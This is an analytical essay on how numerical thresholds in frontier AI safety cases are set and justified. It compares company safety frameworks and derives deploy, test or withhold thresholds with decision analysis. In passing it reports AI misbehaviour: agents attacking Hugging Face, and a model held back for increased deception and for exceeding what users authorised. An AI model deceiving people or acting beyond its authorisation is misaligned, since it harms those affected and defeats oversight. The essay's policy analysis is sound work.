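# How numerical thresholds in AI safety cases are justified

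## What is a numerical threshold in an AI safety case, and what would justify one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use and setting. A developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to release a product, and a reviewer or regulator then examines it. The practice comes from hazardous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), other sectors adopted it after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that design rules did not push firms to assess the safety of whole systems. Researchers and some developers now want safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

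A safety case has a main claim, an argument and evidence. For a company that wants to release a chatbot to the public, the main claim might be that the release does not unacceptably increase the risk of a biological attack. The argument might be that an untrained attacker would need help with several difficult laboratory steps, and that the chatbot cannot give it. The evidence could include the chatbot's test scores on those steps and a report from outside specialists who tried to extract the help and failed. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the company's argument convinces them otherwise.

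The word "unacceptably" in that main claim still needs a definition, which can be numerical. A threshold, or bar, is a value fixed in advance at which a decision changes, for example from deploying a system to withholding it.

### Three kinds of threshold

A risk threshold limits the probability of a stated harm over a stated period. It can also limit expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. A confidence threshold is the least probability of being true that the main claim must have before anyone acts on it. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards and stands in for a risk threshold. All three could appear in one sentence of a safety case:

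> "We are at least 95% confident that this model, which completes fewer than 20% of the tasks in our test of weapons-related laboratory skills, has a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more."

Here the confidence threshold is 95%, the capability threshold is 20%, and the risk threshold is one in ten million per year. The risk figure comes from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who offer the sketch to show the form of a safety case and do not claim it would be sufficient. The other two figures are invented.

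Confidence and risk are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. The one in ten million is how often the disaster would happen if the company's argument is sound. The 95% is the probability that the argument is sound, which leaves up to a 5% chance that it isn't.

Both numbers appear in a worked case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A government office has two people score suppliers' bids, and replaces one of them with a language model. No bid has a provably correct score, so the researchers compared pairs of reviewers. On 200 synthetic bids, two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human paired with the model 2.8%. Lee and colleagues compared the 2.8% with a limit of 5%, at a confidence level of 95%. The choice of limit can matter a lot, because a mixed pair at 4.9% would also have met this one but failed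 the separate comparison with human pairs.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Most thresholds that AI developers publish are capability thresholds. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) asked whether limits on risk itself would be better. They call such limits more principled because the public cares about harm, and capability is only one of its causes. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared, so two equally capable models can pose different risks. The amount of computation used to train a model, which some laws use as a trigger, is an even less direct proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

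Risk is also much harder to evaluate than task performance. A tester can give a model a hundred tasks and count the successes, but events that should happen only once in ten million years are too rare to count.

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds:

- A limit on harm to society brings a company's conduct closer to what society worries about, with no proxy in between that might turn out to be the wrong one.
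- Different dangers can share a unit, such as expected deaths, so a company can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. (The authors concede that risk estimates alone would allow this, with no threshold at all.)
- A threshold ties the estimate to a decision, which makes it harder to commission a risk estimate and then ignore it.
- A company that has named its limit in advance cannot look at an estimate and discover that this much risk was acceptable all along.
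- A limit on risk leaves the choice of safeguards open, so regulators do not freeze today's methods into law. The price is that they need a lot of expertise to check compliance.

However, the authors regard the difficulty of estimation as the main limitation. Past incidents are few, so estimators rely on models and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare, very large harms. Scientists poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

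Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its supplier to foresee or be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same difficulty in deciding liability, where causing a harm is not enough on its own to make someone liable. A regulator could likewise specify which effects count, perhaps starting with single events that do large-scale damage.

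A threshold also gives companies a reason to underestimate risk. The paper proposes that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. Setting a threshold requires value judgements about what a life is worth, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. People will disagree about all of these, but companies already make these judgements implicitly every time they release a model.

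The paper recommends a compromise. A company should first set a risk threshold, then build a risk model that maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm. It should use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company makes its decisions mainly by testing against it. Risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies can rely more on risk thresholds.

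This advice is sensible, but it does not remove the estimation problem. A capability threshold that a company derives from a risk estimate is no better than the estimate. The uncertainty moves from the day of release to the day the company sets the threshold, which helps somewhat because outsiders have time to dispute the estimate and the test at release is cleaner. The advice also lets a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax, if the capability brings large benefits or there is good reason to distrust the estimates. These grounds are reasonable, but a company engaged in motivated reasoning would also cite them.

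A developer that uses a capability threshold must still say how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues insist that showing a model falls below the thresholds in the company's policy is not enough. The safety case must also explain why a model below them is safe enough, and that explanation depends on what level of risk is acceptable.

### A threshold without a reason

Several of the arguments above support having a limit but not any particular value. For example, a company that commits to a limit of one in a thousand is bound as firmly as one that commits to one in a billion.

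An example from Lee and colleagues shows how little a threshold can explain. An organisation has a new AI system for analysing processes, with a risk threshold of 0.25. Testing and field data put the system's risk score at 0.18. Because the score is below the threshold, the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment.

The comparison is correct, but it is the only reasoning in the example. If the organisation had chosen 0.15, the same system with the same evidence would have failed, and the example contains no reason to prefer either figure. It is also unclear what 0.25 measures. It could be a one-in-four chance of some harm, or a point on a scoring scale.

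Such details can change a number without changing the risk. Koessler and colleagues report that the American space industry once limited the risk from each of three launch hazards to 30 in a million, then moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The figure more than tripled, but the permitted risk stayed about the same. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a baseline. But the baseline could be the world without current AI systems or the world with competitors' models in it. If the baseline also includes forecasts of what competitors will release, each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

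Lee and colleagues use the 0.25 case only to illustrate statistical reasoning. Their template for threshold-based safety cases includes a justification of the thresholds, consistent with policy or regulation, and a record of how the developer selected them. They also reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often underspecify the acceptability criteria, for instance by claiming that a system is no worse than a baseline without establishing what assurance the baseline had.

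Developers have few outside standards they can cite to justify a threshold. Feakins and colleagues point out that other hazardous fields derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI does not yet have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists both setting risk criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk among the areas with unresolved problems.

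### Four senses of "justified"

Someone who asks an organisation to justify its 0.25 could be asking for any of four things.

**Calculated from gains and losses.** An analyst estimates what people gain if the system works and what they lose if it fails, then finds the level of risk at which the two balance. This derived threshold rises when the gain rises and falls when the loss grows. According to Koessler and colleagues, few regulators have set limits by systematic cost-benefit analysis, with shipping the notable exception. Shipping regulators took their figure for how much benefit outweighs one death from aviation, because aviation has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They measured the benefit by company revenues. For AI, that measure would miss a great deal, since revenue may not reflect a fundamental scientific advance.

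**Consistent with risks already accepted.** On this view, a threshold is sound if it matches the risks people tolerate elsewhere, such as on the roads or in other industries. Most regulators seem to have set limits by reviewing and copying existing ones, and many have settled on one in a million per year for the death of an individual. There is no such agreement on accidents that kill 1,000 people. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, a 100,000-fold range. The threshold of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch falls within that range, but so would one a thousand times stricter. Consistency therefore rules out very little until someone has argued for one comparison over the others, and Koessler and colleagues doubt that any industry offers benefits comparable to those of AI.

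**Agreed by a legitimate procedure.** A number can have authority because the right people chose it in the right way, for example a regulator after public consultation. Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators, not companies, set risk thresholds, because much of the possible harm would fall on outsiders, which weakens a company's incentive to set a strict limit. Feakins and colleagues share the decision among regulators, users and developers. A fair procedure can settle who should set the number, but it does not single out a value, since two equally fair procedures might produce different ones.

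A threshold can be useful because developers share it. If they all work to the same number, reviewers can compare one safety case with another, and no company can choose a more lenient standard. Such a threshold is conventional, meaning that another value would have worked as well if everyone had kept to it. But a threshold that allowed disasters would be a bad one however many companies had adopted it.

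A threshold can be justified in one of these senses but not in another. A regulator might follow every proper step and adopt a limit that a calculation of gains and losses would not support. An industry might commonly use a figure that nobody with the authority to impose risks on the public ever approved. So when a developer calls its threshold justified, it matters which of the four senses the developer means, and whether any of them can support a number for AI.

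## Which thresholds do AI developers use, and what reasons do they give?

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, a document in which a company lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and says what it will do if a model has them. These frameworks mostly use capability thresholds written in words rather than numbers. Developers usually explain why they watch for a given danger, but rarely why they set the threshold at a particular level.

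The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful AI, compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It also looked for frameworks from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but found no public ones.

| Developer and version | What changes the decision | Unit | Reason given for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to automate AI research | Words, plus a rate of progress at the top research level | None; the company was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" |
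| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: the model increases existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it opens new ones | Words, with a more quantitative test for AI research at Critical | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels", such as substantial help to an attacker | Words | "Ongoing analysis", without details |
| Meta, July 2025 | Whether a model can "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Words | Threat scenarios, with the details withheld |
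| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to restricted questions; dishonesty on a test | Test scores: below 1 in 20 and below 1 in 2 | No link to a threat scenario |

The companies use the same terms differently. OpenAI requires extra safeguards for a model at its High level and halts development only at the Critical level. Meta does not release a model that reaches its high level.

Meta gives the clearest account of its threshold's purpose. It starts from catastrophic outcomes, describes one or two scenarios that could lead to each, and gives examples of the abilities that would make a scenario possible. It reasonably keeps the detailed steps private for security. But its high risk level begins where a model gives an attacker "significant uplift", meaning extra help beyond what the attacker could do without it. Someone still has to decide how much help is significant, because the scenarios only show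 what kind matters.

### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to arguments

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The Future of Life Institute reads the policy's capability thresholds as defining "acceptable" risk, meaning the most risk that Anthropic was willing to manage with its existing safeguards. A model that crossed a threshold needed stronger safeguards.

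Anthropic also used uplift ratios in weapons-related trials. An uplift ratio is the performance of people who have the model's help divided by the performance of people who don't. The ratio alone does not show how large the risk is. A hypothetical model that doubles an attacker's chance of success might raise it from 1% to 2%, or from 30% to 60%. The risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, which a trial cannot measure.

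The company's "sustained 2x" test for AI research has a similar gap, because it doesn't connect the speed of progress to a probability of harm. The threshold is a lasting doubling of the pace of progress. Testers would still have to agree on how to measure progress and which years count as normal, but a doubling is easier to check than Google DeepMind's equivalent, under which a model must "substantially" accelerate progress beyond historical rates. Google DeepMind's threshold isn't connected to a probability of harm either. Faster research is dangerous if safeguards can't keep pace, so a derived threshold would need an estimate of how fast safeguards can improve.

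In February 2026 Anthropic replaced much of this approach with version 3.0 of the policy, saying that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new version requires the company to publish regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of planned safety measures. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

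According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy replaces the old safety levels with a requirement for analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety. For known types of biological and chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic aims to make a "strong argument" that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The company admits that this standard leaves flexibility and that people will disagree about which arguments are strong.

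This is closer to a safety case than the old policy, since the company has to argue that the risk is acceptable rather than just point to a test score. But thezvi objects that fixed levels were meant to bind Anthropic even when keeping its word became difficult. He argues that a company that both writes the argument and judges its strength can always convince itself if the stakes are high enough. He sympathizes with the view that nobody knows yet where all the limits should be, but thinks it's a bad sign if a company can't name any.

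Anthropic has since given outsiders a larger role. According to its April 2026 change log, it authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses the worry about Anthropic judging itself, but it doesn't specify how strong an argument must be.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, consists of claims with probabilities expressed in words. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

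These two claims have to be combined, because a catastrophe of this kind requires both the misalignment and a failure to stop it. The resulting probability depends heavily on how a reader interprets the words. Reading "very unlikely" as 5% and "somewhat likely" as 60% gives a 2% probability of catastrophe (5% multiplied by the 40% chance that prevention fails), while reading them as 1% and 75% gives 0.25%. These percentages are illustrations, not Anthropic's, but because the results can differ this much, a reviewer would want an agreed range for each term before multiplying.

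People can also agree on a word such as "low" while disagreeing about the reasoning behind it. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, questioned a risk report's method but affirmed that the risk was low.

### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, defines severe harm to include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI wrote this document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, which appears to be why it uses these figures. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework, with the High and Critical levels, remains the foundation of its approach. The two documents may define catastrophic risk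 differently.

OpenAI's definition specifies only the harm, while the sketch by Buhl and colleagues also gave a yearly probability. The figure of 50 deaths therefore determines which dangers OpenAI studies, and the definition covers such an incident whether its chance is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, then sorts models into three tiers for each danger. In cyber offence, a Tier 2 model gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI says that the cyber tiers are measurable and that it decides in advance which test results would suggest a model may have reached a new tier,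 but the tier descriptions contain no scores.

OpenAI bases its decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, rather than on test scores alone. It treats the abilities it draws out of a model in testing as a minimum, because users may later find better ways to use the model. It also applies safety margins, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. That last rule puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold, but OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be to rule out a crossing.

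The same is true at the next step, when OpenAI decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because they were out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

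### xAI's numbers

xAI does publish numerical limits. As the Future of Life Institute reports, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK. SecureBio, a non-profit that researches biosecurity, worked with xAI on the test behind the biology and chemistry limit.

Anyone with access to the tests can check these limits, which is an advantage over "significant uplift". But the institute found that the limits are "not tied to any specific threat scenarios" or to particular safeguards. The framework mentions safety training and filters but does not specify how a failed test would change them.

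The missing link between answer rate and risk matters because even a low answer rate can be dangerous. A model that answers 5% of restricted questions is right at xAI's limit. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a person who rephrased a forbidden question twenty times would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Whether an answer helps would depend on the question, what the person could already find elsewhere, and the many steps between an answer and a weapon. A risk model might show that a limit of 1 in 20 is strict enough or far too lax.

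xAI's limit on dishonesty, which it uses as a threshold for loss-of-control risk, is even harder to interpret. A model that lies in 49% of the test's cases passes. Dishonesty is plausibly connected to loss of control, since people cannot easily supervise a model that misleads them, but it would take a separate argument to show that the risk becomes unsafe near 50%.

### How an outside evaluation scored the frameworks

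In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, which they define as the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity.

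All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, usually because they used subjective terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A measurable condition would have counted even if it was qualitative rather than numerical. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to state an explicit risk tolerance for two reasons. A company sets a tolerance through the safeguards it chooses to build, but outsiders can't examine that tolerance unless the company states it. Stating it also lets people see when the company later weakens its standard. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to pair each level of ability with safeguards strong enough to keep the remaining risk below the tolerance, which a company can't check if it has no tolerance to compare that risk with.

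In this evaluation, companies lost marks for departing from a framework proposed by Campos and others, and Campos is one of the evaluators. The evaluators scored whether a commitment was present on paper, not how good it was or how well companies kept it, so Anthropic's 34% does not measure how safe the company was. The scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

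The evaluators calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve, and the result somewhat supports the companies.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk tolerance is in the last row, where even the combined best practices score lowest. A company could improve its governance a great deal by copying its competitors or established industries, but it has less to copy for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may still be under development.

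### Marginal risk and the shifting baseline

Several companies judge a model partly by the risk it adds to what already exists. Meta's most serious level applies only if a model can "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that matches available tools would not reach it. In the 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework, as quoted by AiNews, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" after a rigorous check. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

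A good argument for this approach is that withholding a model prevents only the harm it would have added. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model protects nobody and deprives ordinary users of its benefits. Anthropic also argues, in a passage thezvi quotes, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The careful developer would lose influence over how the technology develops. Added risk can also be easier to estimate than total risk, because testers can compare people who use the new model with people who use existing tools.

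Every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose each new model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, measured against the world on the day of its release. After twenty releases, the yearly probability could have risen by about 1 in 500, even though every model met the limit.

Total risk can go uncounted even when nothing changes over time. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and an attacker needs only one of them. The yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1% if at least one model is available and zero if neither is. Each company includes the other's model in its baseline and correctly calculates that its own adds no risk, so both companies pass and neither counts the 1%. Stelling and colleagues warn of a related effect, in which companies that measure risk relative to competitors collectively weaken their standards over time.

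A fixed baseline would prevent the drift, and OpenAI uses one. OpenAI defines its Tier 2 threshold for biological and chemical weapons by how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A new model therefore can't seem harmless just because other models released since then offer similar help. However, the comparison grows less realistic each year, and might eventually lead OpenAI to restrict a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have.

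According to thezvi, Anthropic's remedy is for its Risk Reports to say when a model poses a substantial absolute risk even though its marginal risk is small. This would make a rise in total risk harder to overlook but would not limit it. A limit on total risk would require companies to agree on how to divide the permitted amount among themselves, and OpenAI's recent proposal for shared safety checks leaves the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

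### What OpenAI now requires of a safety case

OpenAI began to use the term "safety case" for its own training runs in autumn 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

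The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists their main headings, which include written dissents (in which staff imagine how the run might fail), approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, the ability to pause a run, and a complete account of the residual risk. None of the headings he lists is a numerical limit on that risk. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement, but not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the method of listing risks, presumably because a list can leave out a risk that turns out to matter.

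OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. The company says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This wording sensibly ties the standard to what a model can do and reach, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

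The definition matters more now that some work requires an approved safety case. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job at OpenAI in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to one. Whoever approves these cases must therefore have some standard for deciding, whether or not it is written down.

### The case for bars in words

Developers have a serious defence of qualitative thresholds, based first on the limits of current testing. Tests measure a proxy for danger, under laboratory conditions, with today's methods of drawing out a model's abilities. OpenAI points out that some tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. A score also becomes out of date if users find a better way to prompt the same model. Any probability of catastrophe calculated from such tests would involve so much guesswork that its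 precision would mean little.

A published number can also do harm by looking more certain than it is. Managers may treat it as a measurement, and engineers may train a model to pass the test without making it safer. xAI's limits, for example, are precise, but it is unclear how what they measure relates to danger. With a vague threshold, it is at least clear to everyone that they have to use judgement.

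Finally, a threshold must be open to revision, because developers can't foresee which abilities will matter. A number fixed too early may turn out to be so strict that the company will abandon it and damage its credibility, or so lax that the company can meet it and stop looking for problems. Developers who use broad judgement can respond to problems that no threshold covers. OpenAI held back its model GPT‑6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to exceed what users had authorised, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development.

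These decisions show that companies without a published risk limit sometimes stop. They are weaker evidence that the companies stopped because of a safety standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the Astra decision as normal business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Outsiders also had no way to predict either decision, and "keep up with development" does little to help them judge when a pause should end.

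The defence is a strong argument against letting a number alone decide, which Koessler and colleagues also advise against, but a weaker one against stating a tolerance at all. A company can publish a wide range instead of a single figure, and OpenAI already estimates probabilities for three kinds of danger. A company can also revise a number as easily as a phrase, and outsiders will notice the change more easily. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They also found that observers struggle to tell a weakened commitment from a legitimate adaptation when there is no log of changes and the reasons for them.

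The immaturity of the science also counts against the developers' own conclusions. If nobody can say whether the probability of a catastrophe is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a million, it is hard to see how developers can judge it acceptably low. People can often tell that a model is safer than the last one without measuring the risk of either, but that is a judgement about marginal risk, and it supports a release only if the last model was safe enough.

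## How does decision analysis derive a threshold from gains and losses?

A developer can replace a phrase such as "significant uplift" with a number calculated from what people would gain and lose. The method comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. In the simplest case, the developer can either deploy a system or withhold it. The system is either safe or unsafe, and nobody knows which.

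| | The system is safe | The system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Gain of B | Loss of L |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

B and L are differences from what would have happened if the developer had withheld the system, which is why the bottom row contains zeros. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, the threshold follows in four steps:

1. Deploying brings the gain B with probability 1 − p and the loss L with probability p. Its expected value (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, added up) is (1 − p)B − pL.
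2. Withholding has an expected value of zero.
3. Deploying is therefore better only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL.
4. Rearranging gives the rule: deploy only if p is below B / (B + L).

This value, written p*, is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If the loss is 99 times the gain, p* is 1 in 100, whether the gain is a thousand dollars or a billion.

Subtracting p* from one gives a confidence threshold for a safety case. If p* is 1%, the claim that the system is safe must have a probability of at least 99%.

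L has to match the meaning of "unsafe". Suppose an unsafe system causes the disaster only one time in ten, and otherwise works as well as a safe one. L is then the average over both outcomes, about a tenth of the loss from the disaster. In the 99-to-1 case, the developer could accept a 10% probability that the system is unsafe, but the probability of the disaster would still be 1%.

### The precedent in medicine

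In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer published a rule in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for deciding when to treat a patient who may have a disease. The threshold is the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. As *The threshold model revisited* sets out, it depends on the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and the harm of treating someone who doesn't. It equals 1 / (1 + benefit/harm).

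Withholding an AI system corresponds to treating the patient, since both help if something is wrong and do harm if nothing is. Substituting L for the benefit and B for the harm gives B / (B + L) again.

The threshold can be very low or very high. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be almost certain that a patient has cancer before they start chemotherapy.

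Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers a patient who may have a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can break loose and kill. He estimates that anti-clotting drugs reduce the short-term risk of death from 10% to 2% for a patient who has a clot. For a patient who doesn't, the drugs carry a 1% risk of fatal bleeding. The benefit is 8 percentage points and the harm is 1, so the threshold probability for treatment is 1/(1 + 8), or about 11%. A doctor who thinks there is a 15% chance of a clot should treat the patient, even though the patient probably doesn't have one.

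Habbema then checks how much the threshold depends on his estimates. If the ratio of benefit to harm could be anything from 15:1 to 5:1, the threshold lies between 1 in 16 and 1 in 6. The decision is clear for probabilities outside that range, but considerations other than short-term deaths matter more within it.

Some evidence suggests that doctors' decisions shift in the direction the formula predicts. *How do physicians decide to treat* reports 41 doctors' responses to different versions of a case of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. In the basic version, 40 chose to treat. In a version with a higher threshold, only 16 did. This does not show that they calculated anything, or that they switched between treating and not treating at the right probability.

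### A worked example for AI

Suppose a new system would bring society $100 billion in benefits during the year before a better one replaces it, but would cause a net loss of $10 trillion if it is unsafe. These figures are invented to show how the threshold depends on them. In billions of dollars, the threshold p* is 100 / (100 + 10,000), or about 1%.

The loss is probably harder to estimate than the gain. If it could be ten times smaller or larger than estimated, the threshold could lie anywhere between about 0.1% and 9%. A developer that trusted its estimate of p could still deploy if p were 0.01% and withhold if it were 20%, but would have no clear answer at 1%. If the loss had no obvious upper limit, the threshold would fall towards zero.

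The threshold also depends on the baseline for B and L, which is what would happen if the developer withheld the system. If a competitor would release a similar one anyway, withholding prevents less harm and sacrifices less benefit. If B and L shrink in proportion, p* stays the same. But if attackers need only one such system and can get the competitor's, L falls to zero, and p* rises to 100% if B stays above zero.

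### Waiting for better information

So far, withholding has meant abandoning the system, but a developer can usually also wait and run more tests. Albert (1978) warned in *Decision Theory in Medicine* that analysts are likely to leave out important options when a problem is ambiguous or the technology is changing rapidly. Both conditions apply to AI.

Suppose three months of testing would settle whether the system is safe. If the benefits arrive evenly over the year, deploying now instead of waiting gains only a quarter of them, so B falls to $25 billion. The loss stays at $10 trillion, and the threshold drops to about 0.25%. If the system has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, deploying it now has an expected value of about $50 billion. That is better than abandoning it but worse than waiting three months, which has an expected value of about $75 billion.

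In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a test. The doctor should not treat below the lower threshold, should treat without testing above the upper one, and should test and act on the result in between. In Habbema's example, an X-ray examination of the veins makes it almost certain whether there is a clot but kills 0.2% of patients. The examination is worth the risk only if the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

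Most tests are less accurate than that. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how to derive the two thresholds from the original treatment threshold and the test's accuracy. The same reasoning applies to the AI example. The table below assumes that the tests never fail a safe system, fail only some unsafe ones, and have no drawback other than the delay. If the system passes, the developer deploys it after three months.

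| Share of unsafe systems the tests catch | Deploy now if p is below | Test first if p is between | Abandon if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% | 0.25% and 100% | Never |
| 80% | 0.31% | 0.31% and 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% and 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 0.99% | No such range | 0.99% |

The delay reduces the benefit by a quarter, so the tests must catch more than a quarter of unsafe systems for there to be any range in which testing makes sense. Developers who propose a delay and critics who demand one should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn.

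The developer might also release the system only to vetted customers. If that brought $30 billion in benefits and limited the loss to $500 billion, it would be better than abandoning the system whenever p was below about 5.7%. A full release would be better than the restricted release only if p was below about 0.7%. Each additional option adds another threshold, so developers who compare only "deploy" and "abandon" in a safety case may justify the wrong threshold.

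### Whose gains and losses count

The 1% threshold in the example is based on everyone's gains and losses. A developer that considered only its own would get a different threshold. Suppose it kept the entire $100 billion gain but bore only 1% of the $10 trillion loss, because the rest fell on people who could never recover it from the company. Its own loss would be $100 billion, the same as its gain, so its threshold would be 50%.

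When the system's chance of being unsafe is between 1% and 50%, the company's interests conflict with society's. At 20%, releasing the system would, on average, earn the company $60 billion and cost society $1.9 trillion.

In practice, users receive much of the benefit, which lowers the company's threshold. If the company kept a fifth of the gain and still bore 1% of the loss, its threshold would be about 17%. It would match society's only if the company's share of the gain equalled its share of the loss. A company that keeps little of the benefit but would take the blame for any accident might instead withhold a system that society would want.

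Making developers pay for the damage they cause would narrow the gap, but only up to a point. The owners of a company worth $300 billion can lose at most $300 billion, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a worse one does not change their calculation.

A published risk threshold could therefore bring a company's conduct closer to society's concerns, as Koessler and colleagues hope, only if whoever set it used society's losses. The formula also produces a number from the company's own losses, so when a company reports a derived threshold, outsiders need to know whose losses it used.

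### From one release to many

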